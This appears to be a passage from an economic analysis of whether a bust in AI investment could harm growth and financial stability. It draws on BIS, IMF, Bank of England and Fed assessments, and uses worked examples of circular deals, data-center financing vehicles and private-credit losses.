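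Six cases are too few for a reliable forecast, and investment wasn't the only thing that changed in them. The American oil boom of the 1970s, for example, ended in 1981, when the Fed was keeping interest rates extremely high to fight inflation. A slowdown of 1 percentage point is also much milder than the word "bust" suggests, since an economy growing at 2.5 percent would still grow at 1.5 percent.

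### What changed between January and June

Aldasoro and colleagues had judged the risks moderate in January partly because the boom was relatively small. Investment in data centers and computer-equipment factories had reached about 1 percent of US GDP, roughly the same as the shale-oil boom of the 2010s. The rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom was twice as large, and the Japanese and Australian booms were more than five times as large. But the economists added that a stock-market crash could make the damage worse than one would expect from the earlier booms.

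By June the BIS counted the sustainability of AI investment among four main pressure points for the world economy, alongside inflation, financial weaknesses and government debt. It also described the boom as similar in scale and pace to the earlier manias. This shift may be partly because the January bulletin gave the personal views of three staff economists, while the June chapter gives the BIS's own view.

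AI investment had also outgrown the January projections. Aldasoro and colleagues expected annual US spending on data centers to rise by $100–225 billion over five years. According to Wachter and Wachter, the five biggest spenders' capital spending was on course to rise by about $370 billion in 2026, to 2.4 percent of US GDP. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent in the late 1990s. The 2026 figure covers worldwide spending and includes things like Amazon's warehouses, so it overstates US spending on AI. Even so, AI investment no longer looks small by historical standards.

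Conditions in the rest of the economy had also worsened. War with Iran began in late February and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil exports. Inflation rose, and investors began to expect higher interest rates. The BIS feared that a rate increase could itself cause a sharp fall in share prices. Its June warning was conditional, and the BIS still expected AI to raise productivity over the coming decade.

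### What lost investment would do to growth

The BIS cites estimates that AI-related investment added roughly 1 percentage point to US growth in 2025, a large share for an economy that grew by 2.2 percent in the year to the fourth quarter. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, quoted by Carpinelli and colleagues, went further and attributed 92 percent of the growth in demand in the first half of 2025 to computer equipment and software.

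But much of the equipment comes from abroad, and GDP counts only what a country produces itself. When an American company buys a $3 million rack of servers from Mexico, US investment and imports both rise by $3 million. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so GDP stays the same.

The table shows AI's contribution after that subtraction, in percentage points of annualized growth. The first three rows come from Carpinelli and colleagues. The last two come from Soto and colleagues, whose figures appear in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

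| Quarter | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | more than 1 | almost 0.3 |
| April–June 2025 | not given | 0.6 |
| July–September 2025 | not given | 0.2 |
| October–December 2025 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| January–March 2026 | about 1.2 | 0.73 |

The four quarters of 2025 average about 0.3 points, roughly a third of the figure the BIS cites. The forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics, quoted in Fortune (2026), also estimated 0.3 points for the first three quarters. These estimates are inexact because the national accounts have no category for AI. For example, the Fed economists had to count all software and power plants, including those unrelated to AI.

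AI investment contributed more to US growth in early 2026, and it has accelerated since. Spending on information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated that technology investment accounted for half of US growth over the year to the second quarter, though without subtracting imports.

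The effect on growth depends on whether AI investment levels off or falls. Suppose it equals 2 percent of GDP and half of it goes to imports. If it levels off, it stops adding to growth but does not subtract from it. If it drops by half within a year, GDP falls by 0.5 percent directly, and by more as laid-off builders and engineers spend less. *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), from the economics blog Econbrowser, suggests that the fall in imports could cancel most of the lost investment. Much of the loss would then fall on the countries that make the equipment, especially in Asia, which supplies about 60 percent of US imports of AI-related products.

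The effect of a halt on growth also depends on why other business investment has been weak. Pantheon found that spending on equipment other than computers and communications gear fell by 17 percent in the last quarter of 2025. If AI spending has been masking a weak economy, the weakness would become visible when that spending stopped.

Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, favors another explanation, that AI has been crowding out everything else. Data centers compete with other projects for construction workers, and computer prices rose at a 13.1 percent annual rate in the third quarter after falling for decades. If AI is crowding out other projects, a halt would free workers and equipment for them. Both explanations are probably partly right, but other investment would take time to recover, because a company that shelved a factory in 2025 won't be able to build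 it as soon as data-center construction stops.

Investment could also decline more slowly. The research firm Capital Economics expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028, reducing GDP growth (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). It also expects the S&P 500 to end 2027 about 17 percent below its October peak.

### What falling share prices would do to household spending

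People tend to spend more when share prices rise and less when prices fall, which economists call the wealth effect. Economists at the Banque de France, cited by Econbrowser, estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. On that basis, rising share prices produced about half of the 2 percent growth in US consumer spending in 2025.

*AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) reports that US households' shareholdings rose by $10.71 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. If each dollar of gains raises annual spending by 2.7 cents, that increase would add about $290 billion a year.

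*Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (Baker 2026) estimates that a 30 percent fall in share prices would destroy about $24 trillion of wealth. If households cut their annual spending by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, spending would fall by $720 billion a year, or a little over 2 percent of GDP. Baker thinks this drop in spending, together with a collapse in AI investment, would almost certainly cause a recession.

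Furman disagrees because consumer spending is not especially high relative to GDP, even though share prices have soared in the past five years. He concludes that the wealth effect has shrunk to about 1 cent per dollar since the pandemic, which would cut the loss in Baker's example to $240 billion.

The table applies both estimates to three falls in share prices, using Baker's implied total of $80 trillion for share wealth and a GDP of about $31.5 trillion. The first row uses the S&P 500's approximate fall between 9 October and 4 December. The last uses Baker's figure for the stock market's fall after the dot-com boom.

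| Fall in share prices | Wealth lost | Spending lost at 1 cent per dollar | Spending lost at 3 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $5.6 trillion | $56 billion (0.2% of GDP) | $168 billion (0.5%) |
| 30% | $24 trillion | $240 billion (0.8%) | $720 billion (2.3%) |
| 50% | $40 trillion | $400 billion (1.3%) | $1,200 billion (3.8%) |

These amounts are probably too high for the United States, because foreigners own some of the shares and some of the spending Americans cut would be on imports. But households now hold more of their wealth in shares than they did in the dot-com era, so they would lose more from the same percentage fall. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper, also projected substantial declines in spending if the S&P 500 fell by 25, 35 or 50 percent.

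Some evidence counts against Furman's low estimate. Consumer spending grew at a 3.8 percent annual rate in the third quarter, while total wages had risen only 0.6 percent over the year after inflation. Baker infers that richer households were spending their stock-market gains, though people were also saving less. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that real consumer spending stalled in October, when AI shares fell, even though incomes rose 0.7 percent. A wealth effect would produce this pattern, but a single month of data can't confirm one.

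Consumer spending could slow even if share prices don't crash. In August, Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimated that if household wealth stayed flat in 2026 after inflation, consumer spending would grow about 1 percentage point more slowly, taking about two-thirds of a point off GDP growth. By November, the blog's benchmark was a $3 trillion fall in the stock market during the fourth quarter, which it did not expect to make growth negative. Baker's recession forecast assumes a loss eight times as large.

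Using the simplified figures above, a halving of AI investment and a 30 percent fall in share prices would together reduce GDP by roughly 1.3 to 2.8 percent. The US economy grew at an average annual rate of about 2.2 percent over the four quarters to September, so a loss at the low end of that range would leave it growing slowly, while one at the high end would probably mean a recession. The full effect might take more than a year to arrive, and the estimates don't include a credit squeeze.

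The Fed would normally respond to a slump in spending by cutting interest rates, as it did throughout 2001. But in October prices were 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier by the Fed's preferred measure, nearly twice its 2 percent target. The slump would eventually bring inflation down, but until then the Fed would have less room to cut rates.

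## How could losses spread among AI companies and their lenders?

The estimates above leave out a credit squeeze. An AI bust could cause one only if the losses reached banks or other large lenders, which could happen in several ways.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, tried to measure how common circular financing is. The BIS economists sort it into three types. In the first, a supplier invests in its customer, as when a chipmaker buys shares in an AI lab that uses its chips. In the second, a customer invests in its supplier, for example to help a neocloud pay for a data center that the customer wants to rent. In the third, two companies sell to each other and one also invests in the other. Microsoft, for instance, owns part of OpenAI, rents computers to it and builds OpenAI's models into its own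 products.

The economists started with 1,246 AI firms, from chipmakers to application developers. They combined investment records from PitchBook with records of who sells to whom from another data company, FactSet, and found 972 investment relationships between AI firms from 2021 to 2025. In 16.1 percent of the deals between AI firms, an investor and the company receiving the money also did business with each other. These circular deals made up 46.4 percent of the total value and were, on average, more than four times as large as the other deals. In 64 percent of circular relationships, the investor was the supplier.

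Deals with at least one AI investor accounted for 55.2 percent of the investment that AI firms received. An estimated quarter of the total came through circular deals.

This is a broad measure. If ten AI companies together invest $10 billion in a lab, and one that contributed $500 million also sells the lab chips, the whole $10 billion counts as circular. Two firms also count as business partners if they traded at any time in the five years, even if the trade had nothing to do with the investment. The 46.4 percent therefore shows how closely the largest deals tie AI companies together, but a much smaller share of the money returns to the investors as sales.

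An IMF review covered 14 transactions since 2023 in which funding was exchanged for promises of future revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, against $1.4 trillion of promised revenue.

The two counts differ because the IMF added up the dollars in a few very large deals, while the BIS economists calculated percentages across hundreds of relationships, most of them much smaller. The IMF also counted only deals that included a promise of revenue, whereas the BIS economists required only that the companies had traded at some point. The BIS data end in 2025, and the IMF's review appeared in October 2026.

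Based on the IMF's totals, even if the companies spent all $950 billion of the funding on the promised purchases, they would need another $450 billion, plus money for salaries and other costs. That money would have to come from paying customers or new investors.

There are good reasons to make such deals. Frost and colleagues point out that a supplier can see more easily than a bank can how heavily a customer uses its products and how quickly the customer is growing, so it may sensibly fund a young company that a bank would turn down. A customer may invest in a supplier to secure scarce chips or computing power. Built In, a technology news site, notes that the deals also let startups use hardware they couldn't otherwise afford.

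UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* gave two further reasons for calm. The funding depended on performance, unlike the fixed commitments of the telecommunications bubble, and analysts expected the four biggest technology companies to have $203 billion of free cash flow in 2025. The cash-flow argument is much weaker now that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are spending more cash than they take in.

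A supplier's profits can come to depend on money it provided itself. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. The chipmaker reports a profit of $7.5 billion, but in effect it has spent $2.5 billion making chips and exchanged them for shares in the lab. If the lab fails, the chipmaker in effect loses only that $2.5 billion. Its own shareholders could lose much more, because if they valued the company at 20 times its yearly profit, those sales added $150 billion to its value.

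Vamvakidis and Wu warn that trouble at a company whose suppliers have invested in it would reduce both the suppliers' expected revenue and the value of their stakes. Anyone who had lent to a supplier based on its orders and investments would see both shrink at the same time.

Lenders may also have less security than they think. Quartz (2026) reports that the BIS found that the terms of circular deals are often poorly disclosed and that companies risk pledging the same asset more than once. If a company used $1 billion of chips to secure two loans of $800 million each, each lender might think its loan was safe. But if the chips then sold for $600 million, $1 billion of the $1.6 billion owed would go unpaid.

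### From lease to loan to guarantee

A hyperscaler can avoid most of the borrowing for a new data center by letting an off-balance-sheet vehicle own it. In March 2026, bankers told Insurance Journal (2026) that this was becoming the usual choice for AI data centers. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a note from the same month, describes how the arrangement typically works. The figures in the following example are invented.

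A group of investors sets up the vehicle to build a $10 billion data center. They put in $2 billion, including $400 million from the hyperscaler for a minority stake. The vehicle borrows the other $8 billion from private credit funds, insurers and similar lenders at 7 percent interest, and must repay it in equal parts over six years.

The hyperscaler then leases the data center for $2 billion a year. In the first year, $560 million of the rent pays interest and $1.33 billion repays part of the loan. That leaves about $100 million for the owners.

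The lenders want the lease to last as long as the loan, but the hyperscaler wants to be able to leave after four years, when the vehicle will still owe about $2.7 billion. They agree that if the hyperscaler leaves and the data center sells for less than the remaining debt, the hyperscaler will pay the difference. If the data center sold for $1.7 billion, the hyperscaler would owe about $1 billion.

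Because of the lease and guarantee, the lenders rely on the hyperscaler's credit almost as if they had lent to it directly. But the hyperscaler's accounts show only its $400 million stake, the yearly rent and, once the lease begins, a liability for the remaining rent. The BIS note calls this arrangement "shadow borrowing."

The note identifies three ways in which a vehicle could pass on financial trouble. The first is difficulty replacing a loan that falls due. A bank that pays for construction and expects long-term lenders to take over when the building opens may be stuck with the loan if those lenders have lost interest by then. The second is that private credit funds tend to lend freely in good times and pull back in bad ones, which could easily leave a bank in that position.

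The third risk is that the guarantees come due. A hyperscaler is most likely to leave a data center when demand for computing is weak, which is also when the building will sell for the least. A company that has guaranteed dozens of data centers could then owe payments on many of them at once, while its cloud business is earning less.

Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov wrote the note, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). On 27 October, Eren observed in *Building AI on credit* (2026) that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were paying for a rising share of AI infrastructure. The long terms are reassuring because a financing vehicle that doesn't need to refinance for years can survive a few bad months in the credit markets.

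Vehicles can also be part of circular deals. According to EconoTimes's account of the Bank of England's November report, the same company can finance a project, supply it with equipment and buy its services, which makes it hard to tell who would bear the final loss.

### Who holds the debt

Private credit funds and insurers hold much of the vehicles' debt. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from different countries, studied these lenders in May. Its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) puts the private credit market at $1.5–2 trillion at the end of 2024. That figure covers only direct loans to medium-sized companies, so it may leave out some of the largest data-center loans.

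The report cites an estimate that AI-related borrowers accounted for 34 percent of private credit deals in 2025, twice their average share over the previous five years. Aldasoro and colleagues calculated a much lower share, 8 percent, partly because they looked at all outstanding loans, including those made years ago. The two estimates may also be based on different definitions of an AI company. The board also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that private credit would supply $800 billion for AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2028.

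The funds get most of their money from large investors such as pension funds and insurers. These investors are well suited to holding long loans because most of the payments they owe are due years or decades from now. Private credit makes up about 10 percent of North American life insurers' investments, by one rough measure. Most national supervisors put it below 5 percent of all insurers' assets.

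But some insurers take more risk than average. Private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money, have been buying life insurers too. At the end of 2024, insurers linked to private equity had about 27 percent of their portfolios in structured securities, which are built from pools of loans, compared with 12 percent at other large insurers. In the United States, insurers backed by private equity now have nearly $900 billion of insurance liabilities, up from $67 billion in 2012. Some private equity firms manage the securities their own insurers hold, so they may be slow to admit that those securities have lost value.

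Pension funds can spread trouble to other markets even if their own losses are modest. They usually promise a private credit fund a set amount and pay it in stages when the fund asks. If the fund asks for money during a crisis, a pension fund may have to raise cash by selling government bonds or shares, which it can sell faster than private loans. Vamvakidis and Wu add that pension funds and insurers increasingly rely on the same asset managers, so many of them could sell at the same time.

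Banks are exposed because they lend to private credit funds. Regulators reported about $220 billion of these credit lines to the Financial Stability Board, including undrawn amounts. Estimates based on commercial data range from $270 billion to $500 billion. The regulators' total is less than 0.5 percent of bank assets, but some banks lend a larger share than others. At one bank in a sample from the end of 2023, loans to private credit lenders were 4.4 percent of assets. For a bank with $5 of capital for every $100 of assets, loans on that scale would equal nearly all of its capital.

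Banks have other connections to private credit. About half of the companies that borrow from private credit funds also have bank credit lines, which they can draw on when they run short of cash. Banks also pay private credit funds to take on some of the risk of the banks' own loans. If another bank has lent the fund the money to do this, some of the risk stays in the banking system. The Financial Stability Board calls these arrangements "circles of risk."

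Private credit could also lose money if AI succeeds. *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), a BIS bulletin from July, looked at business development companies, American funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized firms. They had lent about $115 billion to software companies, around a fifth of all their lending, and AI could take over some of those companies' work. The bulletin found no effect on the loans yet. The risks may partly offset each other, since an AI bust that hurt data-center loans would probably reduce the threat to some software companies.

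### How one missed revenue target could spread

Suppose an AI lab expects revenue of $40 billion next year and plans to spend $45 billion, and investors have agreed to cover the $5 billion difference. Revenue is only $30 billion, and the investors refuse to provide more. The lab has to cut $10 billion of spending, so it cancels $8 billion of chip orders and stops renting a data center that costs it $2 billion a year.

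The chipmaker loses $8 billion of sales on the canceled orders but saves the $2 billion it would have spent making the chips, so its profit falls by $6 billion. It also loses $5 billion on its shares in the lab, which it bought for $10 billion and which are now worth half that. Its total loss is $11 billion. Nvidia could absorb a loss of that size, since its latest quarterly profit was about six times as large, but its share price would fall.

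The data center belongs to a vehicle like the one above, funded with $2 billion from its owners and $8 billion of debt, but no hyperscaler has signed the lease or guaranteed the loan. For simplicity, suppose the lab leaves soon after the building opens and pays nothing for breaking the lease. A new tenant offers $1.2 billion a year. That rent covers the interest but less than half of the scheduled repayment, so the vehicle defaults. The lenders sell the data center for $6 billion. The owners lose everything they put in, and the lenders lose a quarter of their money.

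A private credit fund lent the vehicle $4 billion, an insurer lent $3 billion and a bank lent $1 billion. The fund therefore loses $1 billion, the insurer $750 million and the bank $250 million.

The fund had also borrowed, финancing its $10 billion of loans with $3.5 billion from its investors and $6.5 billion from the same bank. According to the Financial Stability Board, banks lend funds up to 65 percent of the value of the loans they pledge, so this fund had borrowed as much as it could. The $1 billion loss falls entirely on its investors, who lose 29 percent of their money. The insurer had supplied half of the investors' money, so it loses another $500 million.

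| | Money at stake | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | $8 billion of orders, $10 billion of shares | $11 billion |
| Vehicle's owners | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Insurer | $3 billion loan, $1.75 billion in the fund | $1.25 billion |
| Fund's other investors | $1.75 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Bank | $1 billion loan to the vehicle, $6.5 billion loan to the fund | $0.25 billion |

Excluding the chipmaker's loss, these losses add up to $4 billion, the amount the data center lost in value. The bank has more money at stake than the insurer but loses much less, because the fund's investors take the first losses. The bank would lose money on its loan to the fund only if the fund's portfolio fell by more than 35 percent.

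The bank's response could still leave the fund short of cash. Before the default, the fund had borrowed $6.5 billion against its $10 billion of loans. If the bank stops counting loans in default, the fund can borrow only $3.9 billion against the remaining $6 billion. It then has to repay $2.6 billion, even though it has lost only $1 billion. Selling the data center may bring in some cash, but that could take months. In the meantime, the fund might have to sell good loans at a discount, which would lower the value of similar loans at other funds.

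The bank may also lend less to everyone else. If it has $1 trillion of assets and $50 billion of capital, a $250 million loss is 0.5 percent of its capital. But to keep the same ratio of capital to assets, it would have to cut its assets by nearly $5 billion. A profitable bank would probably retain a little more of its earnings instead. If dozens of data centers failed in the same year, earnings might not be enough, and the bank would then have to turn away other borrowers.

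### Where the losses could stop

A financially strong tenant would have protected all the lenders in this example. If Microsoft had signed the lease and rented the data center to the lab, it would still owe the vehicle $2 billion a year after the lab left. If it then found a new customer at $1.2 billion a year, it would lose $800 million a year, less than 1 percent of its profit. The lenders' safety therefore depends heavily on who signed the leases. But this protection has limits, since a company that took the same loss on 50 leases would lose $40 billion a year.

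A fund would also lose less in an AI bust if it spread its loans more widely. The fund in the example had 40 percent of its money in one data center. If it had put only 5 percent into AI, the average that Aldasoro and colleagues found, it would have lost $125 million instead of $1 billion, and its investors would have lost less than 4 percent of their money. According to the July bulletin, losses should also spread less among business development companies because they borrow little and make secured loans, though a few large ones share many of the same borrowers.

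Lenders with long-term funding have time to let a troubled loan recover. A life insurer can usually wait because most of its customers can't demand their money all at once. Most private credit funds also lock up investors' money, but a growing number let investors withdraw at regular intervals, often up to 5 percent of the fund each quarter.

In early 2026, investors in several funds asked to withdraw more than those limits allowed. At one $33 billion fund, run by Cliffwater, the requests reached 14 percent. Some managers enforced their limits, so they didn't have to sell loans in a hurry. The Financial Stability Board thinks this may also have encouraged more requests. Investors who expect to receive only part of a withdrawal have good reason to ask early and to ask for more than they want.

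In late 2025, the bankruptcies of First Brands, which made car parts, and Tricolor, which sold and financed used cars, showed how a failure can reach many lenders without causing a crisis. Some of the companies that failed around then had hidden part of their borrowing off their balance sheets, and fraud seems to have played a role. Banks turned out to have lent to the failed companies, to funds that had lent to them and to other investors in them. The failed companies had creditors in 11 jurisdictions. Several lenders reported losses, but markets reacted only briefly. Both First Brands and Tricolor were tiny compared with the AI build-out, so their failure doesn't show how lenders would cope with many large defaults at once.

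### What nobody can measure yet

In the worked example, the vehicle's accounts would show only $1 billion of bank debt. But the bank also supplied 65 percent of the private credit fund's money, so in total it financed $3.6 billion of the $8 billion loan. An outsider would need to see the accounts of both the vehicle and the fund, and know what the fund had pledged to the bank, to work that out. Regulators can't yet do this for the whole market.

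The Financial Stability Board found that official reports often don't identify private credit funds. In the European Union, funds report only their five largest individual holdings, and many of the loans carry no standard identification code. That makes it hard to add up what one borrower owes to different lenders. Insurers often report private loans together with ordinary corporate bonds. Some banks struggle to total their own exposure, because different departments may lend to a fund, to the companies it finances and to its investors.

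The Bank of England's $4 trillion estimate includes the guarantees, but it doesn't show how much of the total would come due in a downturn. That depends on terms such as when a tenant can leave and what price the guarantee covers, and companies rarely publish these terms in full.

Deferred interest can also hide losses on private loans. In about 12 percent of these loans, borrowers add interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. Some agreed to this from the start, while others switched later, often because they were short of money. In either case, a fund can report the interest as income even though it hasn't received the cash. A data center could therefore look healthy in its lenders' accounts for several quarters after its tenant left.

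## What did the IMF and central banks warn of?

The institutions that monitor the financial system have to judge the danger from the same incomplete records. They issue forecasts, scenarios and stress tests, which headlines tend to blur together. A forecast is what an institution expects to happen. A scenario describes what would follow if a specific thing went wrong, whether or not anyone expects it to. A stress test applies a harsh scenario to banks' accounts to find out which would run short of capital. The IMF published all three on the morning of 13 October 2026, at its annual meetings in Bangkok.

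### Three risks that affect each other

The stress test appeared in the *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026), the IMF's twice-yearly review of markets and lenders. IMF staff named three risks that could suddenly make borrowing harder: an AI-driven market correction, a sharp rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. They chose these for how likely each was to cause a shock and how badly it would hurt markets, according to 后 (2026), in Yicai's *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险*.

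None of the three has to end in a crisis. The IMF counts a shock as systemic only if existing weaknesses amplify it enough to damage the supply of credit. By that standard, the falls in AI shares from October to December were only a correction, because most companies outside AI could still borrow without trouble, although CoreWeave could not.

The IMF thought a correction could start if AI investment and profits weakened, or if investors came to doubt that they would last. It acknowledged that the main AI companies had been profitable so far, which made their share prices easier to justify. It also said court rulings on AI could unsettle markets.

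Borrowing could make the correction worse. Hyperscalers now issue 10 percent of the world's bonds with good credit ratings, up from less than 1 percent in 2024, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). The IMF said that neoclouds and other AI companies with lower earnings and more debt could be weak links. It was also worried about the 14 circular deals it had reviewed, in which the companies that received the money owe about $320 billion of the debt.

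Investors have also been borrowing. Hedge funds' share positions and margin loans, which people take out to buy shares, together equal about 15 percent of the advanced economies' GDP. Suppose an investor buys $100 of Nvidia shares with $50 of savings and a $50 loan, and the broker requires the investor's stake to be at least 40 percent of the shares' value. If the price falls 20 percent, the shares are worth $80 and the stake is $30, or 37.5 percent. The investor has to sell $5 of shares to get back to 40 percent. When many investors have to do this on the same day, the price falls further and some have to sell again.

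The second risk, higher bond yields, particularly threatens AI shares because so much of their value depends on profits many years away. Investors value a future profit by comparing it with what a safe bond would earn in the meantime. At a yield of 5 percent, $10 billion of profit due in ten years is worth $6.1 billion today. At 6 percent it is worth $5.6 billion, or 9 percent less. The same rise in yields would reduce the value of a profit due next year by only about 1 percent.

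AI borrowing may also be pushing yields up. The IMF reportedly counted the surge in AI bonds among the pressures on government debt, since both compete for the same investors.

On the third risk, Vamvakidis and Wu write that in more than 70 percent of the cases reported so far in 2026, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers exploited it. The most capable AI models could speed up such attacks but could also help defenders.

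### What the bank stress test found

In the IMF's test, the world's banks were resilient overall, but banks holding 22 percent of global bank assets, up from 18 percent a year earlier, would end up with less capital than regulators require.

A hypothetical bank has $12 of capital for every $100 of risk-adjusted assets, and its regulator requires at least $8. IMF staff estimate what the bank would lose on its loans and bonds in the scenario and what it would earn from its ordinary business. If the net loss is $5, the bank's capital falls to $7, below the minimum, and all of its assets count toward the 22 percent.

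That bank has not failed, because it still has $7 more than it owes. But it would have to raise new capital or lend less, and nervous creditors might not give it time to do either. So the 22 percent measures how much of the banking system would be in a weak position, not the share of assets that banks would lose or the share of banks that would collapse.

The test combines an AI bust with a jump in energy prices, higher inflation and higher bond yields. The published result doesn't separate their effects, so it can't show how banks would cope with an AI bust alone. The rise in yields could account for much of the damage, because banks own large amounts of government bonds. Losses on such bonds helped to bring down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The test is more useful as a guide to what would happen if AI shares crashed while inflation was still high, which is closer to the situation in late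 2026.

The increase from 18 to 22 percent is only weak evidence that banks became weaker. The charts in the IMF's *Online Annex Chapter 1* (2025) show that the 2025 test used a different scenario, stagflation (weak growth with high inflation), so banks may have done worse in 2026 because the test was harder. The measure can also jump when a bank's result changes only slightly. Two banks with 2 percent of global assets each would account for the whole increase if they slipped from just above the limit to just below it. The IMF also found in 2025 that the group of weak banks was smaller than two years before, so the group has not grown steadily.

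Banks' growing ties to nonbanks are probably a better reason to worry. The World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), a Marxist critique that quotes the IMF at length, reports that US banks' loans to nonbanks grew by 18 percent in 2026 and that their exposure to private equity and private credit grew by 30 percent. The IMF did not consider these loans a systemic risk on their own, but wrote that they "could become a meaningful source of losses under severe stress."

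Some of the strain would come from private credit funds' promises to lend companies money on demand. In a squeeze, many companies would ask for it at once, and Vamvakidis and Wu warn that funds short of cash would then cut credit to the companies that needed it most.

Households are in better financial shape than before 2008. Their debts have fallen in recent years and their wealth has grown, so the IMF thought they were unlikely to cause a crisis. They would still spend less if share prices fell.

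### The IMF's forecast and its AI scenarios

The IMF is fairly optimistic about the world economy. It expects growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). For the United States, it expects 2.3 percent in both years. Oil has stayed above $100 a barrel because of the war in the Middle East, but strong AI investment has offset the damage (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*).

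The forecast already assumes that the AI boom will moderate. A gradual slowdown in data-center construction would therefore be no surprise to the IMF, and only a sudden one would upset its numbers. (It also assumes that the Strait of Hormuz will reopen by March 2027, which may be the more doubtful assumption.)

A separate part of the same report, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), covers risks to the forecast. It describes three ways the AI boom could develop, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting. In the best one, companies adopt AI widely, productivity rises, and the economy grows strongly with little inflation. In the second, AI works as promised but chipmakers and other suppliers can't keep up. Inflation and interest rates rise and growth weakens for a while, but the productivity gains eventually arrive.

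In the third scenario, a bust, AI falls short of expectations, or it works but AI companies earn far less than investors had hoped. Investors lose confidence, investment falls in the United States, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. World growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower. The IMF added that an AI system running out of control, or a devastating cyberattack carried out with one, could also destroy confidence.

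If growth in 2028 would otherwise match the 3.4 percent forecast for 2027, the bust would reduce it to about 2.1 percent. Growth this century has been lower only in 2009 and 2020. A loss of 1.3 percent in a world economy of roughly $120 trillion is about $1.6 trillion.

Much of this loss would probably fall outside the United States. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, so even a 2.8 percent drop in US GDP, the high end of the earlier estimate, would directly reduce world output by only about 0.7 percent. The IMF's scenario must involve a deeper US slump, heavy losses elsewhere, or both.

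Trade figures suggest where those losses would be. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that 32 economies now produce 95 percent of the world's growth, compared with 54 in April. The IMF found that the strongest performers had close ties to the AI hardware business and depended little on imported energy. Canceled chip orders would affect a country like South Korea within months, even if no bank had lost money.

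The IMF stressed that the bust was not a forecast, and it did not say which of the three scenarios was most likely. That Friday, its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said she expected some turbulence even if AI eventually delivers, because people tend to expect too much of a new technology at first and too little of it later. She thought the danger was that disappointed investors would pull out before the gains appeared.

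### How the Bank of England's warnings changed

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is legally required to find and reduce systemic risks. Most of the data centers are in the United States, but a bust there would quickly concern the committee because British pension funds and insurers own American shares and bonds, and London is a center for hedge funds and international banks.

The Bank of England's reports became more specific about AI over the year. In December 2025 the Bank said threats to the financial system had grown because of stretched valuations of companies investing in AI, risky lending, and bets on government bonds made with borrowed money, according to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*.

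By July 2026 some of these problems had worsened. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest financial stability report* (2026) highlights a large increase in borrowing to buy shares. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reports that the Bank of England also described AI companies' debt as increasingly complex and opaque. The Bank questioned how large the productivity gains would be and when they would come. It thought several problems were now more likely to happen at the same time, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026).

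The links between these risks matter more than any single risk on the list. If an AI crash and a surge in bond yields each have a 10 percent chance of happening in a given year and are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 percent. If a surge in yields triples the chance of an AI crash to 30 percent, the chance of both rises to 3 percent. A bank might have enough capital to survive either event but not both.

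AI shares had fallen a long way by the time of the Bank's next report, in late November. Even so, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the Bank thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits. The November report also gave figures for the borrowing, including the $4 trillion estimate for the hyperscalers, and added the word "circular" to its description of AI financing.

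The Bank continued to judge British banks resilient, but it mainly described a financial system that would cope less well with a shock than it would have a year earlier.

### The Federal Reserve and other central banks

In Bangkok, Fed chair Kevin Warsh sounded more hopeful than the IMF. He said AI could be the most important economic change of his lifetime and would increase what the economy can produce without necessarily raising inflation, though he acknowledged there could be some setbacks. Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem thought the transition could be disruptive.

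Warsh was talking mainly about the long run and the IMF about the next two years, so both could be right, as they would have been about the internet in 1999. But a bondholder would care more about disruption along the way than about the eventual gains, and in a crash US markets would turn first to the Federal Reserve, which Warsh leads.

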